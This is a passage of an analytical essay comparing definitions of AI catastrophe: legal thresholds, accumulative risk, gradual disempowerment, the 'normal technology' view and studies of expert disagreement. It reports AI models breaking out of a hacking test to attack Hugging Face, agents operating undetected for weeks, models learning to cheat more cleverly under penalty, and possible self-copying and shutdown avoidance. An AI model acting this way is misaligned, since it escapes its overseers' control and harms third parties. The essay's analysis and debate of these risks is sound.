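The definitions also disagree about what kind of event can be a catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent, acting without human supervision, attacks a hospital network, killing 200 people and causing $3 billion in damage. In a second scenario, similar agents carry out a thousand unconnected attacks on small clinics over a year, each killing three people and causing $5 million in damage, for a total of 3,000 deaths and $5 billion. In a third, an AI-run campaign of forged recordings changes the result of a national election, but nobody dies and no property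 is damaged.

| Definition | Hospital attack | Thousand clinic attacks | Corrupted election |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, final RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act | Yes | No, unless they count as one incident | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No, too small | Large enough in total, but probably too slow and repairable | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Not by its numbers | Yes, as harmful manipulation |
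| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Probably | Yes, as harmful manipulation |
| MIT's survey of experts | No | No | Only if democratic norms collapsed |
| 10% of humanity | No | No | No |

The clinic attacks kill fifteen times as many people as the hospital attack, but under the American laws only the hospital attack is a catastrophe. The result depends on what a "single incident" is, which SB 53 does not define and no court has settled. If one company's model carried out all thousand attacks, a prosecutor could argue that they were one incident. The company would reply that they had different victims, dates and attackers.

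OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses its criteria to select abilities to test for, not to classify events. Cybersecurity is already a Tracked Category, so OpenAI would test for the skills behind both kinds of attack. The election case involves persuasion, which OpenAI tracked in the first version of the framework, in 2023, but dropped from the 2025 version.

### The case for a checkable line

The main advantage of a numerical threshold is that outsiders can check whether it has been crossed. After an incident, investigators can establish whether more than 50 people died or suffered serious injuries, but not whether humanity lost 90% of its expected value. A threshold also gives companies, regulators and employees the same trigger for their duties. Without one, each company could decide for itself which risks to include in its safety framework, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it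 had left something out.

A low threshold also covers most of what worries people who define catastrophe as permanent loss. Any event that kills everyone passes a threshold of 50 deaths. A company that looks seriously for ways its model could help kill 50 people with a pathogen should find the ways it could help kill 50 million. Governments can also learn from disasters of this size, but not from extinction.

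The advantage is smaller than it looks, though, because SB 53 sets a number for severity but not for probability. The law requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material" without quantifying either word. Two companies could each estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will contribute to 60 deaths in a year, and only one of them might call that risk material.

Regulators can easily prove that a company failed to publish a document, but it is much harder to prove that it should have foreseen a disaster that has not happened. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

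### Objections and replies

In SB 53, crossing the threshold creates a duty to assess and disclose a risk. An incident that kills 49 people falls below it, but the ordinary law on homicide, negligence and product safety still applies. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act state that their duties add to those in other laws. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics of Anthropic's draft bill said it would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life, but this criticism misreads what a threshold does in SB 53.

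The criticism applies more strongly to Anthropic's bill, where the threshold limits the government's power to stop a model. Under that bill, the government could not stop a model that would probably injure 40 people.

Critics also complain that the numbers are arbitrary. New York halved its figure from 100 deaths to 50 as part of a political bargain, and California's draft also used 100. Defenders can answer that any threshold is arbitrary for cases close to it, as a speed limit is. Choosing 50 rather than 100 also changes few decisions, since nobody can forecast the death toll of an engineered pathogen that precisely. But choosing between 50 deaths and a million does need an argument, because a company would prepare for different attackers and build different safeguards in each case.

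An either/or test also produces odd results near its thresholds. An incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage would meet neither threshold, while one with 51 serious injuries and no damage would qualify. Legislators could fix this by adding the two harms together, but they would then have to state how many dollars equal a death, which the either/or test lets them avoid. A graded scale, such as the one experts developed in 2026 through a Delphi study (a survey in several rounds), would also make the cutoff less abrupt. SB 53 allows some grading, since companies can use several tiers of threshold in their own frameworks.

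The thresholds also don't directly measure recoverability. Under SB 53, $1.1 billion of damage that engineers repair in a month counts the same as $1.1 billion of damage that nobody can ever repair. Counting deaths and dollars does capture some of the difference, since deaths are irreversible and the repair bill for a building or bank account reflects how hard the repair is. But a government's loss of control over its own institutions might cost little money and never be undone. A permanent dictatorship established without bloodshed, one of the worst outcomes on the permanent-loss view, could therefore come about without crossing the threshold.

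The last objection is that a single-incident rule misses harm that many small events cause together. Other laws cover some of that harm. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most state AI laws and proposals deal with matters such as bias and discrimination, which the RAISE Act leaves aside. This division is reasonable when each small harm has its own law and regulator, but it fails when every event is too minor for a regulator to act on and the damage appears only in the total, as it would if a thousand local clinics each treated their attack as an isolated incident.

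## Catastrophe as harm that builds up slowly

Someone who collected the reports from all thousand clinics could add up the deaths. Other harms can't be fully measured by adding them up, because each one leaves society less able to cope with the next. Researchers call the danger that such harms together become a catastrophe *accumulative risk*. People who worry about it think that societies usually fail this way, and that anyone waiting for one decisive event will act too late.

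Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts accumulative risk with decisive risk. Decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent AI that turns everything, people included, into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. Ord uses "catastrophe" only for a single decisive event. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary AI systems each disrupt one part of society, and the disruptions spread and reinforce each other until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

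A definition that looks at one event at a time can miss harm that builds up slowly. Suppose humanity's future loses 2% of its remaining expected value every year. After 35 years about half of it is gone, which would be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's more lenient threshold, but no single year's loss comes close. The loss meets the threshold only if we treat the 35 years as one event.

### From separate harms to a collapse

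Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040, when AI assistants and agents run much of daily life. By then, several kinds of harm have built up separately. Fake and personally targeted content has made reasoned public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch so many people that citizens censor themselves even when they aren't being watched. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and companies have resisted the taxes needed to fund a universal basic income.

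These harms then make each other worse. Citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and democratic institutions weaken further. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, which makes cooperation harder.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and financial markets that were already unstable collapse. Riots break out, and governments struggle to restore order because years of disinformation have eroded public trust. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Each government is absorbed in its own crisis, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

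Kasirzadeh offers this as a thought experiment rather than a forecast. It is not a clean test of the hypothesis, because an attack that blacked out billions of people would be a disaster for a healthy society too. To show that the earlier harms matter, the scenario would need a shock that would overwhelm only a weakened society.

The financial crisis of 2008 is closer to a catastrophe that builds up slowly. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that no single powerful bank causes a crisis of this kind. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its trouble did not lead to stricter rules, and the system still looked sound. Once reserves had fallen far enough, the system could no longer withstand shocks it would have survived earlier.

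But the banks recovered, and past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Those connections explain how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. They also helped scientists produce vaccines within a year. The accumulative view is therefore easier to defend for catastrophes the world could eventually recover from, and Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker version.

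### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how permanent loss could happen slowly, without a collapse. In its account, economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people to work, think and cooperate. The paper suggests that this need for people may matter more than deliberate steering. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that did not need people.

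In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national output for more than a century. People earn the money they spend because someone needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, people will have less to spend, and firms will have less reason to produce what people want. Firms that keep people in charge will lose business to firms that don't. People will also stop learning skills that they expect AI to replace, which will speed up the replacement.

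States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and it limits how badly they can treat people, since police and soldiers can refuse orders. A state that taxed AI companies and automated its police would have less reason for restraint. Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology.

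Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to *rentier states*, which get their income from oil or similar sources and so depend less on their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is false for both countries. Their governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say, so the comparison is much better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would become poor.

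These systems may not correct each other. Governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, for example, but living on state payments reduces people's power over the state and increases its power over them. Owning shares might not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

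In the milder outcome, people stay rich but no longer decide anything important. In the worse one, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* models the worse outcome and concludes that much of the protection would have to come after deployment, from how society integrates AI and meets people's needs. Laws like SB 53, which mostly regulate what developers do, would not provide that protection.

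Competition could lead people to hand over more and more power to AI systems even if each system does exactly what its user intends, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that no central authority sets humanity's goals. They emerge from billions of people and institutions, so many sensible local decisions could together leave humanity unable to choose new goals.

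*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts this as an existential catastrophe only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it, not if they merely depend on AI.

### Harms that people already suffer

Some researchers think that discrimination, surveillance, job losses and concentrated corporate power are already grave, whatever they lead to later. Kasirzadeh cites two well-known studies of discrimination. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for identifying a person's gender from a photo were wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women but for less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care. The software predicted medical costs rather than illness, and because the health system spent less on Black patients than on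 equally sick white patients, it ranked Black patients too low. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 18% to 47%.

No single decision of this kind would cross a 50-death threshold, but the industry estimates that similar software was used on about 200 million Americans a year.

AI could weaken workers' bargaining power whether or not it replaces most human work. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), which applies a Marxist theory of work to computing, argues that machines make employers less dependent on skilled workers but rarely leave people with less work to do. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, expect AI to make most human work unnecessary.

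People who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction often treat their concerns as competing. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI who had just left Google to warn about it, told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Kasirzadeh tries to reconcile the two groups by arguing that present harms could build up into an existential catastrophe. This gives people who care mainly about extinction a reason to take biased software seriously, but only because of what the bias might lead to. People who think a patient's missed treatment matters in itself don't need the argument.

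The two groups also disagree about who should decide. In a 2023 statement, Gebru and three colleagues argued that the people most affected by AI, such as immigrants under automated border surveillance, should have a say in what to do about it. By the same reasoning, they should help decide which harms count as catastrophic. Kasirzadeh mentions the US National Environmental Policy Act as a possible model because it emphasises public participation and open decision-making.

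Victims know better than anyone how grave a harm is, but they may not know that it is happening. Patients whom the software ranked too low could not compare their scores with other people's, so researchers with access to the data had to find the bias. No one can know in advance who might die in a future pandemic, so a panel of present victims would represent only some of the people at risk.

### Which slow harms count

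If catastrophes can build up from small harms, almost any harm could be the start of one. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social harms have existential implications but does not say where the critical threshold lies.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) offers one way to decide which gradual effects count as harm. In its example, someone keeps asking an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and reasonable, but over many sessions the assistant keeps confirming the same story until the user finds it hard to consider any other. Li and colleagues don't count long use as a harm in itself, since repetition can teach or comfort people, and studies have found that people feel less lonely just after using AI companions. An assessor must therefore first specify a bad outcome and then examine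 whether AI use contributes to it.

Kasirzadeh's account of how harms combine suggests the further condition that a harm counts towards a catastrophe only if it makes society less able to absorb or repair later harms. Forged recordings would meet this condition if they left courts unable to trust any evidence, but large numbers of dull AI-written novels would not, however many people read them.

### Finding a moment to act

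Even a government that knows which harms matter may never see a clear moment to act. Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, shows how this can make the *precautionary principle* fail. The principle says roughly that decision-makers should not choose policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Suppose a government rejects anything with more than a 1% chance of causing a collapse, and each of 100 uses of AI has an independent 0.1% chance of causing one. The government would allow every use, but the chance that at least one of them will cause a collapse is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%.

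The principle does not specify whether to judge each choice alone or all of them together. A government could avoid the problem by setting a limit on the total, but Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take such a broad view, given their short-term thinking about climate change.

Slow harms are also hard to prove. Investigators can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of independent judgement leaves no such record. Li and colleagues point out that if someone becomes isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have caused the isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both may be true.

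Vredenburgh proposes testing how resilient a system is before it fails. Since the financial crisis, central banks have relied on stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a sudden shock. A government could similarly switch off the AI in a tax office for a day to see whether the staff can still do the work.

### Whether there is time to change course

Slow harms leave time for correction, which sudden ones may not. In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), Petr Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing only the feedback that makes matters worse, when societies also push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, which makes the same permanent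 loss everywhere less likely. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, adds that people will still be able to vote and regulate.

These objections make the scenarios less likely, but successful pushback depends on bargaining power. The writers won their rules while studios still needed them, whereas the machine-breakers' revolt had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could keep the vote while governments had less and less need to respond to voters. A country that limited AI on its own might also fall behind others. Resistance will therefore probably work best early, when the harm is hardest to see.

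Dependence also makes it hard to change course. Suppose hospitals let AI read every scan and stop training radiologists. If they discover a serious fault fifteen years later, they cannot quickly go back, because training a radiologist takes about a decade and many of the people who could teach have retired. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar worry about armed forces, where small losses of control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority. People may also fail to use the time that slow harm gives them. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, which governments have known about for decades and have not stopped.

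They could use the time to agree on warning signs in advance, as the Singapore delegates asked. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's and workers' shares of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much elections and other democratic processes still influence what governments do.

A warning sign is useful only if someone has to act on it. A government could pass a law now that would automatically tax AI if workers' share of the economy fell from 60% to below 50%. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues for passing a tax on AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The 50% trigger would be arbitrary, since nobody knows at what point citizens' loss of influence becomes critical, and the share could fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Companies would also have a growing incentive to evade the tax, which is why Kulveit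 and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. But voters would have chosen the trigger while the government still depended on their work and taxes.

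## The view that society can absorb and repair most AI harm

A fourth group expects AI to do serious harm but thinks people will adapt to it, as they adapted to electricity and the internet. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave this view its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform work, but call it "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

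### Why the effects would come slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. A lab can improve a model in weeks, but a hospital that wants to use it has to reorganise its work, train its staff and learn where the model fails. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because developers had to keep each round of road testing small enough to be safe. On this account, the effects of AI will arrive over decades, which gives governments and firms time to respond.

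In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI is normal in this sense when it comes to jobs, since growth was average and US unemployment was below 5%. He disagreed about safety, because AI develops dangerous abilities that its makers don't foresee. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because criminals can use a new model without the reorganisation that an institution such as a hospital needs. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

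AI pioneer Yann LeCun goes further and argues that AI's abilities will themselves develop gradually. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he said he expected engineers to build systems about as clever as a cat long before they built anything cleverer than a person, and to add guardrails at each step. He compared this to the jet engine, which engineers made extremely reliable through decades of refinement. He also argued that if somebody built a malicious AI, other people's AI systems would fight it. A sudden jump in ability would undermine LeCun's argument, but it would not by itself undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the economy.

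### Accidents, attacks and resilience

Companies have often competed by neglecting safety, as American steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers did in the nineteenth century, harming workers and customers. Regulators ended such races by making companies pay for the harm they caused, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same approach to work for AI. They point to driverless cars, where Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Their counterexample is social media, where it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm and regulators have been slow to act.

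Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that safeguards inside the model can do much to prevent deliberate misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to detect whether it is for marketing or phishing. Defenders therefore have to rely on protections at the point of attack, such as email filters, safer browsers and staff training. The same defences would help against an AI that acted against its owner's wishes. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. Under that approach, a robot that was sent to get paperclips and stole them because that was quickest would be switched off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

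They recommend *resilience*, which means preparing to limit damage and recover from it, whatever its source. Some of their measures should help however AI develops, such as protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, setting up early warning systems and shielding whistleblowers. Others, such as encouraging companies to release models that anyone can download, would help if AI turns out to be a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue these riskier measures cautiously and be ready to change course. RAND, an American policy research organisation, also treats resilience as a job for individuals, firms and every level of government, and compares it to civil defence.

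### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test of how well they could exploit vulnerable software and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

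*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that many AI safety researchers saw such an incident as a crisis in making AI do what people intend, while most cybersecurity practitioners saw it as a company's neglect of basic precautions. In Hindustan Times's *'Primarily a PR story'*, Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says that OpenAI talks about danger to persuade investors that its technology is powerful, and that the ability to find security flaws also helps people fix them. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (Breakthrough Journal, 2026) argues that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. Its two writers, who have spent their careers separating real environmental dangers from apocalyptic ones, want people to examine the actual pathways to disaster and expect most new risks to resemble old ones.

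These are good reasons not to read the incident as the start of an AI uprising. But it also contradicted the 2025 essay's assumption that the dangers would come mainly after companies put AI to work, because OpenAI's models attacked a real company while still being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan now admit that they gave too little attention to risks during development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

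The essay predicted that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. Since then AI has solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 88 hours, as Dwarkesh Patel notes in a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reply that AI has advanced fast where answers are easy to check and much less on open-ended work. In their trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they think resilience "must become central" to how society manages the risks.

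Kapoor and Narayanan still call the escapes primarily a security problem. They believe that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling more capable agents will take new research. They also believe the law should make companies liable for what their agents do.

### Which harms deserve the word

Narayanan and Kapoor do not define catastrophe, but their approach implies that anyone who warns of one should be able to describe how it would happen and who could prevent it.

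They call a danger that fails this test a *speculative risk*, meaning that its true probability may turn out to be zero once people know more. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements ruled out the impact. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophe from misaligned AI in the same class. They put nuclear war in a different one because no measurement today can settle whether a war will break out. A speculative risk can still be large. While the asteroid's path was uncertain, the 2% chance was a good reason to keep watching it, and would have been a good reason to prepare a defence if the measurements had taken years.

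When a harm can be traced, someone can also be held responsible for it. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on how OpenAI's models behaved rather than what its managers decided could end up making the company's defence for it. Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* makes a related complaint that people discussing extinction get drawn into arguing over how a chatbot could make a pathogen without human hands, and lose sight of disasters that would kill far fewer people but still deserve attention.

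Narayanan and Kapoor would also hesitate to call a disaster an AI catastrophe just because somebody used AI. Terrorists can find information about bioweapons online, but people don't call bioterrorism an internet risk. Calling it an AI risk could lead governments to restrict chatbots when they should be controlling access to dangerous materials.

A definition of catastrophe that requires a traceable cause leaves out harms that build up slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press will matter far more than the catastrophic risks. Yet they class these harms as below the catastrophic level, and their example of social media shows how hard such harms are to trace. A government that reserved its strongest powers for "catastrophes" in this sense would have weak tools against the harms Narayanan and Kapoor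 consider most important.

### How precaution can do harm

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to what governments might do to prevent catastrophe. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens those who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, because it feared that criminals would use the software to hide their messages. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if the government had succeeded, it would have made everyone less safe in order to hinder a few criminals.

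Proponents of this view worry most about *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, for example by licensing developers or banning downloadable models. With fewer models available, thousands of businesses could depend on the same one, and a single flaw would expose them all, as flaws in Microsoft Windows did when computer worms spread in the 2000s. Fewer researchers could study the most capable models for dangers. Governments would also need ever stricter controls, because AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require, and openly available models are only months behind the best. A policy meant to prevent a rare disaster could create lasting concentrations of power, which the accumulative view treats as a path to catastrophe.

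The Hugging Face attack offers some evidence for this argument. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, writes in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that Hugging Face used openly available Chinese models to help contain the attack. A ban on such models would have taken that tool away from the victim. Marcus adds that attackers could strip the safeguards from similar models, and he thinks the net effect is hard to assess.

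Even a short delay can be valuable. If a new model can find flaws in hospital equipment and a downloadable equivalent will appear six months later, holding back the first model gives manufacturers six months to repair the worst flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time, but they object to relying on the delay or extending it through permanent control over who may publish AI research. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes the resulting dilemma, in which many people find the likely government responses almost as appalling as the threats.

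### When AI moves faster than institutions

Slow adoption may make misuse worse. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a small hospital may take years to replace its software. The delays that protect jobs therefore also leave schools, power grids and local governments exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that these are at risk and want governments to fund AI tools that find and fix their flaws. Some defences can also act without a slow approval process. AI agents helped Hugging Face's security team detect the attack, and engineers can build circuit breakers that automatically stop a system when it behaves dangerously.

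Such defences might not keep up if AI starts to improve itself rapidly. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), who used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He thinks a swarm of AI agents might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can. He also argues that training does not reliably remove bad behaviour, because models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This challenges Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat deception as an engineering problem.

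The evidence on speed is mixed. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion reports that METR, a research organisation, examined Anthropic's internal progress and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of its recent acceleration. Both could be right, because AI can speed up progress without the loop becoming self-sustaining.

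In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan concedes that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself. The 2025 essay likewise described what its authors saw as the median outcome and gave no probabilities. But someone who thinks the median future is safe can still fear the worst 5% of futures, which a forecast of the median doesn't address. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees a substantial but somewhat less than even chance of superintelligence in 2027, and argues that any plan that assumes more time is a bad plan. Mowshowitz also rejects plans that would fail if superintelligence took longer, which is a reason to favour measures that help either way.

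### When the first failure is too large

Resilience works best when early failures are small. In 1988 a graduate student released a program to measure the size of the internet, and a bug made it copy itself until it had disabled about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the network. In response, the US government funded the first computer emergency response team. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) suggests that people should expect incidents like the Hugging Face attack, and even welcome them, because they prompt similar preparation.

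That worm destroyed no files, however, and an engineered virus might do far more harm before people learned from it. The economist Noah Smith, introducing Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing such viruses. The survivors would learn a great deal, but too late to prevent those deaths. Marcus complains that people already handle AI's dangers through "afterthought, rather than forethought", and wants developers to slow down or pause.

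Defenders of this view reply with the *continuity hypothesis*, which holds that dangerous behaviour will appear while it is still fairly harmless. Kapoor and Narayanan think the 2026 incidents support this, since the agents were bad at hiding their traces and the public reacted strongly to small harms. But the incidents are evidence only about agents that were caught. Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, said that agents had operated "undetected for weeks" before the attack. Agents that hid better would give less warning.

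The second answer is that society can build resilience before a first disaster. Even with a chatbot's help, a would-be bioterrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can therefore screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps before anyone attacks. In principle, this answers the objection, because such measures also work against a first attack.

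Absorbing and repairing harm depends on governments actually doing these things. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at the necessary legislation, funding and coordination, that its record on resilience is underwhelming, and that the transition to advanced AI won't be smooth by default. Politicians are drawn to restricting companies partly because a president can do it alone. If Congress does not pay for the screening, the choice may be between a restriction that gains a few months and no protection. In that case, even someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI would have a reason to accept the restriction.

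## Why experts reach different conclusions

Paul Christiano and Arvind Narayanan both know that OpenAI's models attacked a real company in 2026. Christiano fears an AI takeover, while Narayanan still sees AI as a technology that people can control. Researchers have tried to explain disagreements like this one by having opponents work together, analyzing interviews with experts, and surveying what experts know.

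### Eight weeks of argument

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts thought extinction was much more likely than superforecasters did. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, and some readers suspected that they had never heard the best arguments for worrying about AI. In April and May 2023 the institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

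The Institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven were safety researchers and knowledgeable generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with an opponent in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median member of the other group spent 31.

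*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that hardly anyone changed sides. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to the fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

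Each group could list most of the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The one notable gap was in the sceptics' summaries. Their own main argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, but they left out the concerned group's reverse argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

Sceptics and concerned researchers can both reach their conclusions by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a sceptic thinks extinction would take five steps, each with a 30% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.24%. Suppose a concerned researcher thinks survival requires three safeguards to work, and each has a 90% chance of working. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27%. Both calculations are correct, but the two people disagree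 about what happens if nobody does anything special. One participant called the sceptic's style of reasoning "default-success" and the researcher's "default-failure".

Adversarial collaborations outside AI can also leave participants' beliefs unchanged. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

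### The search for a decisive question

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute. For the most promising ones, mostly about events before 2030, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about existential catastrophe if the event happened.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the group found these abilities, the concerned participant's estimate would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic's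 would barely move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it did not, the concerned participant's estimate would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19. After weighting the two cases by how likely the pair thought them, the researchers expected the answer to close the gap by only about 1.2 points. Most of that would come from concerned people lowering their estimates if the group did not find these abilities.

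Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1% later, because today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold in future. But a surprise could still change the sceptics' estimates a lot. They gave a median 1% chance that METR would find the abilities, and if it did, their median risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The attack on Hugging Face may be such a surprise, but it does not settle the METR question, which also requires models to copy themselves and resist being shut down.

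People can also agree that something will happen and draw opposite conclusions from it. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about "transformative" growth, defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would reduce the risk, and four saw no difference. Some reasoned that AI capable of producing so much wealth would have to be fairly controllable, and others that it would be powerful enough to be dangerous, so such growth would not settle the disagreement.

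### Wider harms and longer periods

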